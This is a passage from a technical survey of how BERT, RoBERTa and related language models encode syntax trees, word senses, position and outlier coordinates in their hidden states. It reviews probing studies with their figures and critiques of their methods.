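Word depth gives a further check. If the root is at the origin, the squared length of a word's vector in the ideal embedding equals the word's depth, so one matrix should be able to reproduce both distances and depths. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, trained a single matrix for both on layer 7 of BERT-base. It recovered 73.8% of edges, compared with 79.8% for a matrix trained only on distances, and the share of roots it identified fell from 88.0% to 83.3%. The distance objective lets each sentence's tree lie anywhere in the subspace, while the depth objective requires every root to be at the same point. BERT's trees evidently match the ideal shape more closely than they match a shared root position.

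### Trees in hyperbolic space

Chen and colleagues questioned whether Euclidean space is the right setting for trees. The number of nodes in a tree can grow exponentially with depth, but the volume of a Euclidean ball grows only as a power of its radius. In hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius.

They used the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space that consists of all points less than 1 from the centre. The distance between points u and v is

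d(u, v) = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

The denominator shrinks towards the edge of the ball, so distances there become very large. A point 50% of the way to the edge is 1.1 from the centre, a point 90% of the way is 2.9, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3. A tree can therefore have its root near the centre and keep the many words further out well apart.

Their probe uses one matrix to reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers, maps the result into the ball and applies a second matrix there. Training matches squared hyperbolic distances to tree distances. On the Penn Treebank, this probe recovered 83.7% of edges from layer 7 of BERT-base and 85.9% from layer 16 of BERT-large, both about 4 points more than Hewitt and Manning's probe. The advantage was greater for long sentences and for relations that tend to span many words. The best curvature was about −1. As Chen and colleagues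 moved it towards 0, which makes the space flat, the scores approached those of the Euclidean probe.

As a control, Chen and colleagues applied both probes to ELMo's context-free word vectors and to vectors that contain only word order. The hyperbolic probe did slightly worse than the Euclidean one on both, which they take as evidence that it isn't simply a better parser. This control is limited because both probes transform each word separately, so neither can recover much of a tree from vectors that contain no information about it. When the vectors do contain that information, a more flexible way of computing distances could still help, whether or not BERT's own geometry is hyperbolic. Chen and colleagues also say that they can't conclude that the subspace is hyperbolic.

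Later results weaken the case that hyperbolic probes have a real advantage. Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov (2021), in *Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT*, matched tree distances to unsquared hyperbolic distances. On a different collection of English sentences, their probes recovered 78.5% to 78.8% of edges, against 79.2% for the Euclidean structural probe. Their correlation with tree distances was higher, at 0.84 against 0.81. The hyperbolic probes did better in low dimensions, but above 16 dimensions the results grew more similar. So Hewitt and Manning's formula needs the square because it uses Euclidean space, and the square is little evidence about BERT itself. With enough dimensions, curvature isn't needed to recover the trees.

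### One subspace for many languages

Google also released a multilingual version of BERT, which has the size of BERT-base and learned from text in 104 languages. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on it in 11 languages. They also trained probes on all the languages except the one they tested, and on all 11 together. As a baseline they used the same model with its word and position vectors intact but random weights in its layers, which provides the untrained comparison that the original experiment on BERT lacked. The table gives the percentage of edges recovered for four of the languages:

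| | Arabic | Chinese | Czech | English | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 57.1 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 41.5 | 47.9 |
| Random weights | 49.8 | 41.1 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 52.9 |
| Probe trained on the same language | 72.8 | 66.3 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 76.8 |
| Probe trained on the other ten | 70.4 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 70.4 |
| Probe trained on all 11 | 72.0 | 57.8 | 82.5 | 75.9 | 74.1 |

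In English, trained weights score almost 23 points higher than random ones, so the trees aren't just a by-product of BERT's architecture. Layers 7 and 8 of 12 did best, and 64 to 128 dimensions were again enough.

Probes trained without data from a language improved on the baselines by about 70% as much, on average, as probes trained on that language. Transfer worked worst for Chinese, where the gain was only 7 points. Chi and colleagues also measured the angles between the subspaces of different languages and found that languages with smaller angles tended to transfer better to each other, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

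At least for adjectives, the shared subspace represents the link between words largely independently of their order. Chi and colleagues used French, which puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, to test whether the subspace only reflects word order that the languages have in common. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first, such as English and German, recovered 84% of French edges with the adjective first and 86% of those with it second. Probes trained on languages with the opposite order, such as Arabic, recovered 87% and 88%.

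They then examined the direction of each edge by computing B(h_head − h_dependent), an arrow from the dependent to its head in the subspace. They plotted these arrows with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together. The arrows formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations, such as subject or adjectival modifier, and English and French arrows for the same relation fell into the same clusters. The probe had learned only from distances, without labels for the relations.

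### The polar probe

Distances can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because both sentences have the same pattern of edges. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the direction of an edge in the subspace distinguishes them. If every edge from a verb to its subject points one way and every edge from a verb to its object points another, we can tell from the directions which noun does the chasing.

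Their polar probe is a single matrix B trained with two losses. One is Hewitt and Manning's distance loss. The other compares pairs of edges. With s and s′ as the differences between the hidden states at the two ends of each edge, it is the average of

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the edges have the same relation and 0 otherwise. The training sum gives this angular loss ten times the weight of the distance loss. To name the relation of a new edge, the probe compares the edge with the average arrow for each relation and picks the one with the largest cosine, ignoring its sign. The sign then shows which of the two words is the head.

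Diego-Simón and colleagues tested one encoder, BERT-large, and two decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, on sentences from blogs, emails and reviews in the English Web Treebank. All three models gave their best results at layer 16. At that layer, the probe correctly identified 70.2% of edges, including their label and direction, in BERT-large, compared with 60.6% in Mistral and 62.9% in Llama.

With the polar probe, the cosine between two edges with the same relation was higher than between two edges with different relations 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 80% for unprojected hidden states. Learning only distances therefore discards some of the information about relations, even though Chi and colleagues found clusters in the structural probe's subspace. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights did no better than chance.

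Adding directions didn't make the distances less accurate. In Llama, the polar probe recovered as many edges as the structural probe, and it worked best with 128 dimensions. This happened even though matching tree distances conflicts with giving all arrows of the same relation the same direction. In "She said he left", both "she" and "he" are subjects. If "said" is at the origin, "left" is at (0, 1), and both subject arrows are (1, 0), then "she" is at (1, 0) and "he" is at (1, 1). The squared distance between them is 1, but their tree distance is 3. A Pythagorean embedding would need the two subject arrows to be perpendicular, while the polar probe's angular loss pushes them to be parallel. No matrix can satisfy both exactly in such sentences, so the trained probe must be a compromise, perhaps one in which arrows of the same relation have a shared part and an individual part.

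Diego-Simón and colleagues also examined 100 sentences with a nested structure, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". When plotted on principal components, the words of the main clause ("the book fascinates my teacher") had virtually the same positions with and without the nested clauses. The polar layout therefore seems fairly stable as a sentence grows, although a two-dimensional plot can hide differences.

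### Follow-up studies and other models

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, tested how robust the structural and polar probes are, again using BERT-large, Mistral and Llama. Edges between distant words and edges deep in the tree were harder to recover, while the predictability of the words made little difference. Separating a subject from its verb by three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly with distance than the structural probe. The researchers suggest that learning relation types makes the polar probe rely less on how close words are in the sentence.

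*Derivational Probing* (2025) tracks how each part of a sentence's tree develops from one layer to the next. Vigneaux and colleagues describe its main finding as evidence that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. If so, a word's path through the layers would bring it close to the words it connects to directly before the larger parts of the sentence form.

Trees seem to be easier to recover from encoders than from decoders. The gap between BERT-large and the much larger Mistral and Llama suggests this, as do results on the English Web Treebank. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) used structural probes on 13 models and recovered 56% to 67% of the treebank's edges. Auyespek and colleagues had recovered 79% from BERT, though differences in procedure may account for part of the gap. A plausible reason is that decoders can't use later words. When a decoder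 processes "she gave", only the hidden state of "gave" can reflect the link between the two words, whereas in an encoder both hidden states can.

Vigneaux and colleagues extended the structural probe to newer encoders, including ModernBERT-base. As in BERT-base, the share of edges the probe recovered dropped steeply over the first few words of separation and then levelled off. This pattern therefore doesn't depend on BERT's position vectors or on normalising after the addition.

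There is much less evidence for RoBERTa. The structural probe, the edge measurements of Coenen and colleagues, the hyperbolic probes and the multilingual experiments all concern BERT, and some also cover ELMo. The main results for the polar probe cover BERT-large and the two decoders. The only version of RoBERTa that Vigneaux and colleagues tested was trained on sentences with shuffled words, and none of their findings held for it. Ordinary RoBERTa probably represents similar trees, given its architecture and training task, but none of these results show how clearly it does so.

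## The view that grammar, meaning and position have separate subspaces

In 2019, Coenen and colleagues found evidence that the location of a word's hidden state in BERT encodes both the word's place in the sentence's syntax tree and its meaning. They proposed that location can encode both because grammar and meaning use different directions, so two words could coincide in the grammatical subspace and still lie far apart in the one for meaning. Later work has made similar claims about a word's position in the text and the language it belongs to.

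Two small subspaces can overlap, so confirming this view requires showing that the subspaces for grammar, meaning and position are separate, as well as finding a small one for each.

### Where word senses lie

Coenen and colleagues built a tool to look for word senses. It retrieves 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word, runs them through BERT-base, and plots the word's hidden states with UMAP, a method that draws points in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together where possible. The hidden states for "die" formed clear clusters for three of its meanings, and one cluster was roughly ordered by the number of people who died.

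They then measured how well a hidden state's location predicts the word's meaning. They computed the average hidden state (the centroid) for each of 33,362 word senses in SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the sense of each word. They then assigned each new word the sense with the nearest centroid. This method scored 71.1 on F1, which is in effect the percentage of words it classified correctly, because it always gives an answer. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense scored 64.8, and the same method with ELMo scored 70.1.

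The clusters may be less distinct than the plots suggest. Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, applied five clustering methods to hidden states from BERT's last layer. With default settings, none found distinct clusters. After extensive tuning, the best method reached 0.457 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with dictionary senses. For "arms", it found one cluster for weapons and three for limbs, which differed in mood (scared, loving and confident). Yenicelik and colleagues conclude that word senses in BERT form regions that run into each other and are intertwined with grammar and sentiment.

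This is compatible with the F1 score, because a classifier only needs the senses to occupy different regions, and those regions can share a border. But it is evidence against reading the clusters as reflecting meaning alone. The senses of "die" also differ in grammar, since it is a verb when it means to stop living and a noun when it means a gaming cube.

### Joining two sentences

If location encodes sense, a misleading context should move a word towards the wrong sense. Coenen and colleagues tested this with 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. One pair used "went" in "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". They ran each sentence through BERT-base on its own, then joined the two with "and" and ran the combined sentence.

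Each keyword's ratio is its cosine similarity with the centroid of its own sense divided by its cosine similarity with the centroid of the other sense. A ratio below 1 counts as a misclassification. At the last layer, the average ratio fell from 1.43 for single sentences to 1.28 for joined ones, and the misclassification rate rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratios, so the extra length didn't cause these changes.

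The "river bank" test of Di Sipio and colleagues showed that a clue moves "bank", but not in which direction. In this experiment, the word moves in a direction that the researchers predicted. They consider this a weakness of attention, because a word picks up meaning from its neighbours even when they belong to an unrelated statement. Still, more than 90% of the keywords stayed closer to the right sense.

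### A subspace for word senses?

The next step was to look for a subspace in which senses separate more clearly. Coenen and colleagues trained a matrix to raise the cosine between uses of a word in the same sense and lower it between uses in different senses. They allowed each average to move by at most 0.1, because otherwise the matrix just pushed well-separated clusters further apart. They then repeated the nearest-centroid test on the projected hidden states. As a control, they used random matrices of the same size:

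| Dimensions kept | Trained probe | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 71.26 | 70.74 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 |
| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 |

The trained probe's score does not drop when it is reduced to 128 dimensions. This is weaker evidence for a special subspace than it seems, because a random projection to 128 dimensions scores 69.56, which preserves about three quarters of the advantage that unprojected hidden states have over the most-frequent-sense baseline.

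Random projections do this well because they roughly preserve distances. After suitable rescaling, squared distances in a random projection to k dimensions have a typical relative error of about √(2/k), which is 12.5% for 128 dimensions and 35% for 16. A centroid that is clearly the nearest in the full space will usually still be the nearest after a 12.5% error. Good results in a low-dimensional projection are therefore weak evidence for a sense subspace. The gap between the columns is better evidence. It widens from 0.5 to 4.3 points as the number of dimensions falls, which indicates that sense information is somewhat concentrated in certain directions but far from confined to them.

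Applying the trained probe to the joined sentences lowered misclassifications only from 8.23% to 7.31%, so most of the confusion between senses is in the sense directions themselves.

To show that this subspace is separate from the grammatical one, Coenen and colleagues compared their sense probe A with Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe B. The matrix ABᵀ contains the dot products between A's directions and B's, so it would be zero if every direction in A were perpendicular to every direction in B. Its singular values, which measure a matrix's strength along each of its main directions, fell towards zero faster than those of A or B. Coenen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes are orthogonal.

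A faster fall in the singular values of the product of two probes is not convincing evidence that their subspaces are separate, because two identical probes can show the same pattern. If both had singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 along the same three directions, their product would have singular values of 1, 0.25 and 0.01, which also fall faster. A better test is whether the product is small overall. Even if it is, chance would explain much of the separation, because a vector in one random 64-dimensional subspace of BERT-base's 768 dimensions has on average only 8% of its squared length in another.

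### Testing grammar and meaning together

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, devised a more direct test. Any structural probe amounts to a rotation V of the hidden states, followed by a stretch along each of the new axes and another rotation, which doesn't affect distances. The squared distance between words i and j is therefore

‖d ⊙ V(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

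where d is a list of stretch factors and ⊙ multiplies matching numbers. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one V for several tasks and a separate d for each. If a factor in d is zero, the task ignores that axis. Tasks that use different axes then occupy perpendicular subspaces.

They applied this to BERT-large. The tasks were to predict the distance between words in the dependency tree, in WordNet, in word order and, as a control, in random trees. WordNet is a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy in which, for example, "dog" comes under "animal". Each task also had a version for depth. Sharing the rotation among all the tasks reduced the correlation with true distances only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.832 for the dependency tree and from 0.803 to 0.792 for WordNet.

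After joint training, the probe for dependency distance used 126 of the 1,024 axes. It shared 23 of them with the probe for distance in word order, 30 with the probe for random trees, and none with either WordNet probe. The WordNet distance probe used 263 axes when trained alone, and a random set of that size would share about 32 with the dependency probe. The lack of overlap with the WordNet probes is the best evidence for separate subspaces in BERT. *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (2021) extends the method to multilingual BERT and nine languages.

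The result is limited because the WordNet distances depend on a word's dictionary form, not on its sense in the sentence. The test therefore separates grammar from something closer to the word's identity than to the contextual meaning that Coenen and colleagues studied.

Decoders give a similar but less tidy picture. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, worked with DeepSeek-V3, a very large decoder. To isolate a sentence's grammar, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. To isolate its meaning, they averaged its translations into six languages. They then removed the direction of one average or the other from the sentence's vector:

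| DeepSeek-V3 (decoder) | Identifies the part-of-speech sequence | Finds a paraphrase in three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning removed | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Grammar removed | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Grammar and meaning separate well on these tests. But Acevedo and colleagues also compared the nearest neighbours of sentences with those of their paraphrases, and this measure dropped noticeably when they removed grammar, whereas removing meaning left grammatical similarity largely intact. They conclude that the separation is partial and asymmetric. Together, the two averages account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers.

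Separate subspaces needn't be perpendicular. Suppose a model adds a times (1, 0) and b times (1, 1), two directions 45° apart. The result is (a + b, b), and subtracting the second number from the first recovers a exactly. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that in the decoder Pythia-410M, grammar and meaning separated best when the subspaces could meet at any angle, less well when they had to be perpendicular, and worst when each had to consist of single neurons. A test that requires right angles, such as the shared rotation in BERT-large, could therefore miss some of the separation.

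### Small subspaces inside larger ones

How few dimensions does a grammatical property need? Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, projected BERT-base's hidden states onto d dimensions and trained a small neural network to read a property from the result. They looked for the smallest d that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. Their control tasks used the same kinds of labels but assigned them arbitrarily. At layer 8 they found:

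| Property | Accuracy | Dimensions | Accuracy, arbitrary labels | Dimensions, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 88% | 7 | 75% | 256 |
| Type of grammatical relation | 90% | 5 | 25% | 64 |
| Which word is the head | 81% | 13 | 71% | 12 |

The model evidently encodes parts of speech and relation types in few dimensions, since arbitrary labels needed far more. The control task for syntactic heads needed no more dimensions than the real task, which Hernandez and Andreas attribute to the control being too easy. At layer 1, parts of speech needed 5 dimensions in the trained model and 14 in an untrained BERT, which was also less accurate.

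They also found that in many layers, the part-of-speech subspace contained a smaller one, with roughly half the dimensions, that was enough to tell kinds of noun apart (singular from plural, for example), and another that did the same for verb forms. This nesting failed for nouns in layers 0, 1 and 4. None of these subspaces was confined to a few neurons. When they searched for individual neurons that would preserve accuracy on parts of speech, they needed about 512 of the 768.

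A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Hernandez and Andreas tested whether removing the noun and verb subspaces changed BERT's predictions. They masked either the subject or the main verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", and altered only the last hidden state at the mask. Removing the four noun dimensions weakened BERT's preference for "author" over "authors", and removing the three verb dimensions weakened its preference for "is" over "are". Each removal hardly affected the other choice. BERT also still predicted nouns and verbs in the right slots. The total probability of nouns in the subject slot fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, and that of verbs in the verb slot from 0.54 to 0.50.

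Removing less than 1% of the dimensions has a strikingly specific effect. However, the intervention comes after all the layers have run, so it shows that BERT's output step uses these directions, but not whether earlier layers use them to compute agreement. The experiment also covers only grammatical properties, so it separates nouns from verbs but doesn't show whether either is separate from meaning.

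### Axes for language and position

XLM-R has the same kind of architecture as BERT and RoBERTa and was trained to restore masked words in 100 languages. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) describes XLM-R's hidden states for each of 88 languages by their mean and main directions of variation. For the median language, this description used 335 of the 768 dimensions.

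In the middle layers, the languages' subspaces were nearly parallel. Once centred on their means, they differed on average by the equivalent of a rotation of less than five degrees and a modest stretch. The languages differ mostly in where their means lie. Adding the difference between two languages' means to a hidden state made XLM-R more likely to predict words of the other language. Combined with a projection onto that language's subspace, this raised the share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowered the original language's share from 75% to 21%.

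Chang and colleagues then searched for the directions that best separate tokens by position or part of speech. Along these directions, tokens from all languages fell into the same pattern. Nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate groups, and positions lay along curves, spirals and rings. A curve can encode how far into the text a word is, while a ring can encode only its position relative to nearby words.

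Axes for language and position computed at one middle layer gave nearly identical plots at the other middle layers, so tokens hardly moved along them from layer to layer. A token's path through the layers could therefore be almost still in these subspaces while turning sharply in the full space.

Many of the axes were perpendicular, including those for position and for the difference between nouns and verbs. Chang and colleagues caution that this may mean little, because small subspaces of a large space tend to be perpendicular anyway and the properties they picked were unlikely to be correlated.

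### Splitting a hidden state into parts

A simpler method needs no trained probe. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each hidden state using only averages:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + rest(c, t)

Here c is the text and t is the position in it. The global mean is μ, pos(t) is the average at position t across all texts minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c minus μ. The remainder is what these three terms leave over. For example, suppose a single coordinate has values 5 and 7 at the two positions of one text, and 1 and 7 at the same positions of another. The global mean is 5, the position parts are −2 and 2, and the context parts are 1 and −1. The first value, 5, is then 5 − 2 + 1 plus a remainder of 1.

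In BERT-base, the position parts occupied about 12 or 13 dimensions on average across the layers. The strongest variation due to position was on average 0.78 times as strong as the strongest variation in the hidden states as a whole. This ratio rose from about 0.47 at the input to 0.98 at layer 5, then fell to 0.60 at the last layer. Position followed a less smooth curve in BERT than in the decoder GPT-2, with slow waves accounting for 70% of the pattern of similarities between positions in BERT and 99.5% in GPT-2.

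Song and Zhong also report that position and context are nearly perpendicular. This is partly a result of arithmetic, because the position parts and the context parts each sum to zero, so the dot products between them average exactly zero in any model. Only the size of the individual cosines is informative. The paper reports 0.046 for BERT, against a random baseline of about 0.1, but describes this figure as an average cosine in one place and as the largest one in another. If 0.046 is the average size, BERT's position and context are no closer to perpendicular than random directions in 768 dimensions, which would give about 0.03.

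"Context" here also means only the component shared by every word in a text, so it reflects the topic. Identity, sense and grammatical role vary from word to word and end up mostly in the remainder, which Song and Zhong say is not negligible. Their method therefore separates position from topic but leaves grammar and meaning together.

### An encoder with separate channels

In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) built the separation into a model by modifying NeoBERT, an updated relative of BERT from 2025. Each hidden state in their six-layer model has a channel of 48 numbers for position and a channel of 720 for everything else, which they call semantic. Attention adds the scores from both channels and a learned adjustment for the distance between tokens. The channels mix only inside the feed-forward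 network, which then writes to each of them separately. The model predicts masked words from the semantic channel alone.

The learned position vectors had a simple structure when position had its own channel. Two principal components held 94.1% of their variance, compared with 23.4% in a baseline that adds position vectors to the input, as BERT does. The position vectors of BERT and RoBERTa are also spread over many more components than those of the separate channel.

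However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. The baseline has no adjustment for distance, so its position vectors also have to encode which words are close together, which requires fast-changing patterns. Lequeu and colleagues suggest that position can be this simple when the model also has information about distance.

They also tested how well a linear probe could recover a token's position in the text. The scores are R², the share of variation that the probe explains:

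| | First layer | Fifth layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channels, whole hidden state | 0.99 | 0.92 | not measured |
| Separate channels, semantic part only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Position added to the input | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Rotation inside attention | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The baseline with added position vectors loses most of its position information in the last layer. To find out why, Lequeu and colleagues trained another version of the separated model in which the output step read both channels, and its position channel also lost information at the last layer. Masked-word training therefore seems to remove position information from the final hidden states to make room for the prediction, which is consistent with the decline Song and Zhong measured in BERT's later layers.

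Even this model did not keep position and content fully separate. A word's position within its sentence could be read from the semantic channel (an R² of about 0.75 in the middle layers) but hardly at all from the position channel (0.06). The position channel learned to group tokens by sentence when a shared feed-forward network could mix the two channels, but not when each channel had its own. Useful information about position evidently depends on content, such as where the full stops are.

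This makes a strict division unlikely in ordinary encoders. Nothing in BERT keeps position and meaning apart, and mixing them has advantages even in a model designed to separate them. An encoder also doesn't need the division to work well. On GLUE, the separated model averaged 0.78, against 0.79 for the baseline with added position vectors. The separated model scored best on 42 of 65 linguistic properties in a set of probing tests, with a large gain on sentence order, but it was also about 6% larger than most of the models it was compared with.

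ModernBERT, a newer encoder, also encodes position by rotation inside attention. Given the low scores for rotation, it may not have a large position subspace like the one Song and Zhong found in BERT.

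## The view that a few coordinates shape most of the space

The cosine similarity between hidden states in BERT and RoBERTa depends largely on one or two of the 768 coordinates, whereas subspaces for grammar, meaning and position have anywhere from a handful of dimensions to a few hundred. On this view, several well-known results about the shape of the whole space mostly reflect those one or two coordinates.

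### The narrow cone

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how far hidden states depend on context in BERT-base, ELMo and the decoder GPT-2. Ethayarajh took sentences from the SemEval similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, which use the same words in many contexts, and left out words with fewer than five distinct contexts.

The study first measured anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions, as the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. This average would be 0 if the directions were spread evenly. In BERT, it was above 0 in every layer and generally rose with depth, although it was much higher in the next-to-last layer than in the last. The hidden states therefore occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, the average was close to 1.

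Three further measures describe the effect of context:

- Self-similarity is the average cosine between the hidden states of one word in different sentences. If context made no difference, it would be 1.
- Within-sentence similarity is the average cosine between each word of a sentence and the mean of all its words.
- Maximum explainable variance is the share of the variance in one word's hidden states that lies along their first principal component. It is meant as an upper limit on how well a single fixed vector could replace them.

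All three measures are hard to interpret when the vectors lie in a narrow cone. If random words had an average cosine of 0, a self-similarity of 0.95 would mean that context has little effect, but if they averaged 0.99, it would mean that a word's uses differ from each other more than unrelated words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline from each measure at each layer. For the two similarity measures, the baseline is the average cosine between random words. For explainable variance, it is the share of variance that the first principal component of random words explains.

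After this correction, self-similarity in BERT fell with depth, so the upper layers seem to depend more on context. Function words such as "the", "of" and "to" had among the lowest self-similarity at every layer, although they have few dictionary senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts matters more than its number of meanings. Within-sentence similarity also fell in BERT's upper layers, except at layer 12. Words in the same sentence were always more alike than random words in BERT, but hardly more alike at most layers of GPT-2.

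The most quoted result is that a fixed vector explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states, in every layer of all three models. Ethayarajh inferred that fixed vectors would be a poor replacement for hidden states, and that BERT does not simply choose from a short list of sense vectors. But the first components of BERT's layer 1 worked well as fixed vectors. They scored 0.315 on SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of word similarity, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText, two standard collections of fixed vectors.

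The 5% figure probably doesn't measure what it was meant to. If vectors of equal length have an average cosine of c and their mean isn't subtracted, their first principal component accounts for at least a share c of their total squared length. Random words in one layer of BERT have an average cosine of about 0.5, and uses of the same word are more alike than that, so the share should be over 50%. Ethayarajh reports less than 5% for BERT even before the correction. Most likely, the calculation subtracted each word's mean, as standard principal component analysis does. The mean is the best fixed vector for a word, so the 5% would describe only the variation left after removing that vector.

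### One large coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each term separately over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If anisotropy belonged to the space as a whole, every coordinate would contribute a similar amount. Instead, one coordinate dominated in BERT and two in RoBERTa (both in the base size):

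| Layer | BERT: average cosine | Largest share | Second share | RoBERTa: average cosine | Largest share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.07 | 16% | 8% | 0.14 | 73% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 54% | 5% | 0.44 | 85% | 8% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 79% | 1% | 0.68 | 75% | 18% |
| 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.3% | 0.70 | 67% | 25% |
| 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 1% | 0.75 | 66% | 26% |

With the five coordinates that contributed most removed, the average cosine similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model tested. The cone therefore lies mostly along one or two axes.

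An example with four coordinates shows how this happens. Suppose the first coordinate averages 20 across all tokens, with a standard deviation of 4, while the other three average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Two tokens have the vectors (24, 1, 1, 1) and (24, 1, −1, −1):

| | First token | Second token | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (24, 1, 1, 1) | (24, 1, −1, −1) | 0.99 |
| Mean subtracted | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (4, 1, −1, −1) | 0.79 |
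| Standardised | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 |

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The tokens agree on two coordinates and disagree on two, so a cosine of 0 is a reasonable summary. Subtracting the mean alone isn't enough here, because the first coordinate also varies more than the others.

With 768 coordinates, the outlier has to be larger. If it equals m for every token, and the other 767 coordinates vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average cosine similarity between tokens is about m² / (m² + 767). For the average to be 0.5, as in BERT's layer 11, m must be about 28.

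Outliers also affect which tokens look alike. In layer 11 of BERT, cosine similarities computed without the top coordinate explained only 5% of the variation in the original similarities. In the last layer of RoBERTa, they explained 57% with one coordinate removed and 30% with three.

Straight-line distances in BERT are much less sensitive. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most variable coordinate, distances explained at least 92% of the original variation up to layer 9, though only 43% at layer 11. Distances are less sensitive because a large value shared by two tokens cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the tokens have outlier values m + a and m + b, the squared distance contains only (a − b)², while the dot product contains (m + a)(m + b), which multiplies the small variations a and b by the large m.

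These results weaken Ethayarajh's finding about depth. Suppose the shared coordinate makes up a fraction *a* of every hidden state's squared length, and two uses of a word have a cosine of *s* in the remaining coordinates. Their full cosine is *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, and subtracting the baseline *a* leaves (1 − *a*)*s*. If *s* were 0.6 at every layer, the corrected self-similarity would be 0.51 at layer 1 of BERT, where *a* is about 0.15, and 0.30 at layer 11, where *a* is about 0.51. The corrected measure can therefore fall with depth even if context has the same effect at every layer. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates and repeated the analysis, self-similarity was consistently high across layers.

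They also compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Standardising improved the match in nearly every layer, except the early ones of BERT, and the last layers no longer looked worse than the middle ones. So the last layers still contain information about word meaning, but the outliers had kept cosine similarity from reflecting it.

### What happens without the outliers

BERT and RoBERTa depend on their outlier coordinates. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where both the learned scale and the learned offset of a layer's final normalisation were unusually large in many layers. BERT-base had two such coordinates. Setting their scales and offsets to zero in all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

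The table gives the loss on masked words (lower is better):

| | Intact | Random coordinates disabled | Outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

When "released" was masked in "Ghostbusters was released on June 8", RoBERTa predicted the word correctly. With its two outlier coordinates disabled, it predicted "never" instead. Disabling both outlier coordinates in a fine-tuned BERT-base lowered its accuracy on MNLI by 28 points.

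However, the model can learn to work without the outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled them before fine-tuning, task scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points. Disabling them only in the last layer also did little harm, so the damage builds up as later layers receive altered input.

Zeroing the same kind of coordinate can also be harmless if it is done after the model has computed its hidden states. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* zeroed the outliers this way, and the vectors became nearly isotropic, or spread evenly across directions. Accuracy at telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences rose by about one point, and classifiers trained on the vectors did about as well as before. The outliers evidently matter for BERT's internal computation but contribute little to comparisons of meaning.

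### Where the outliers come from

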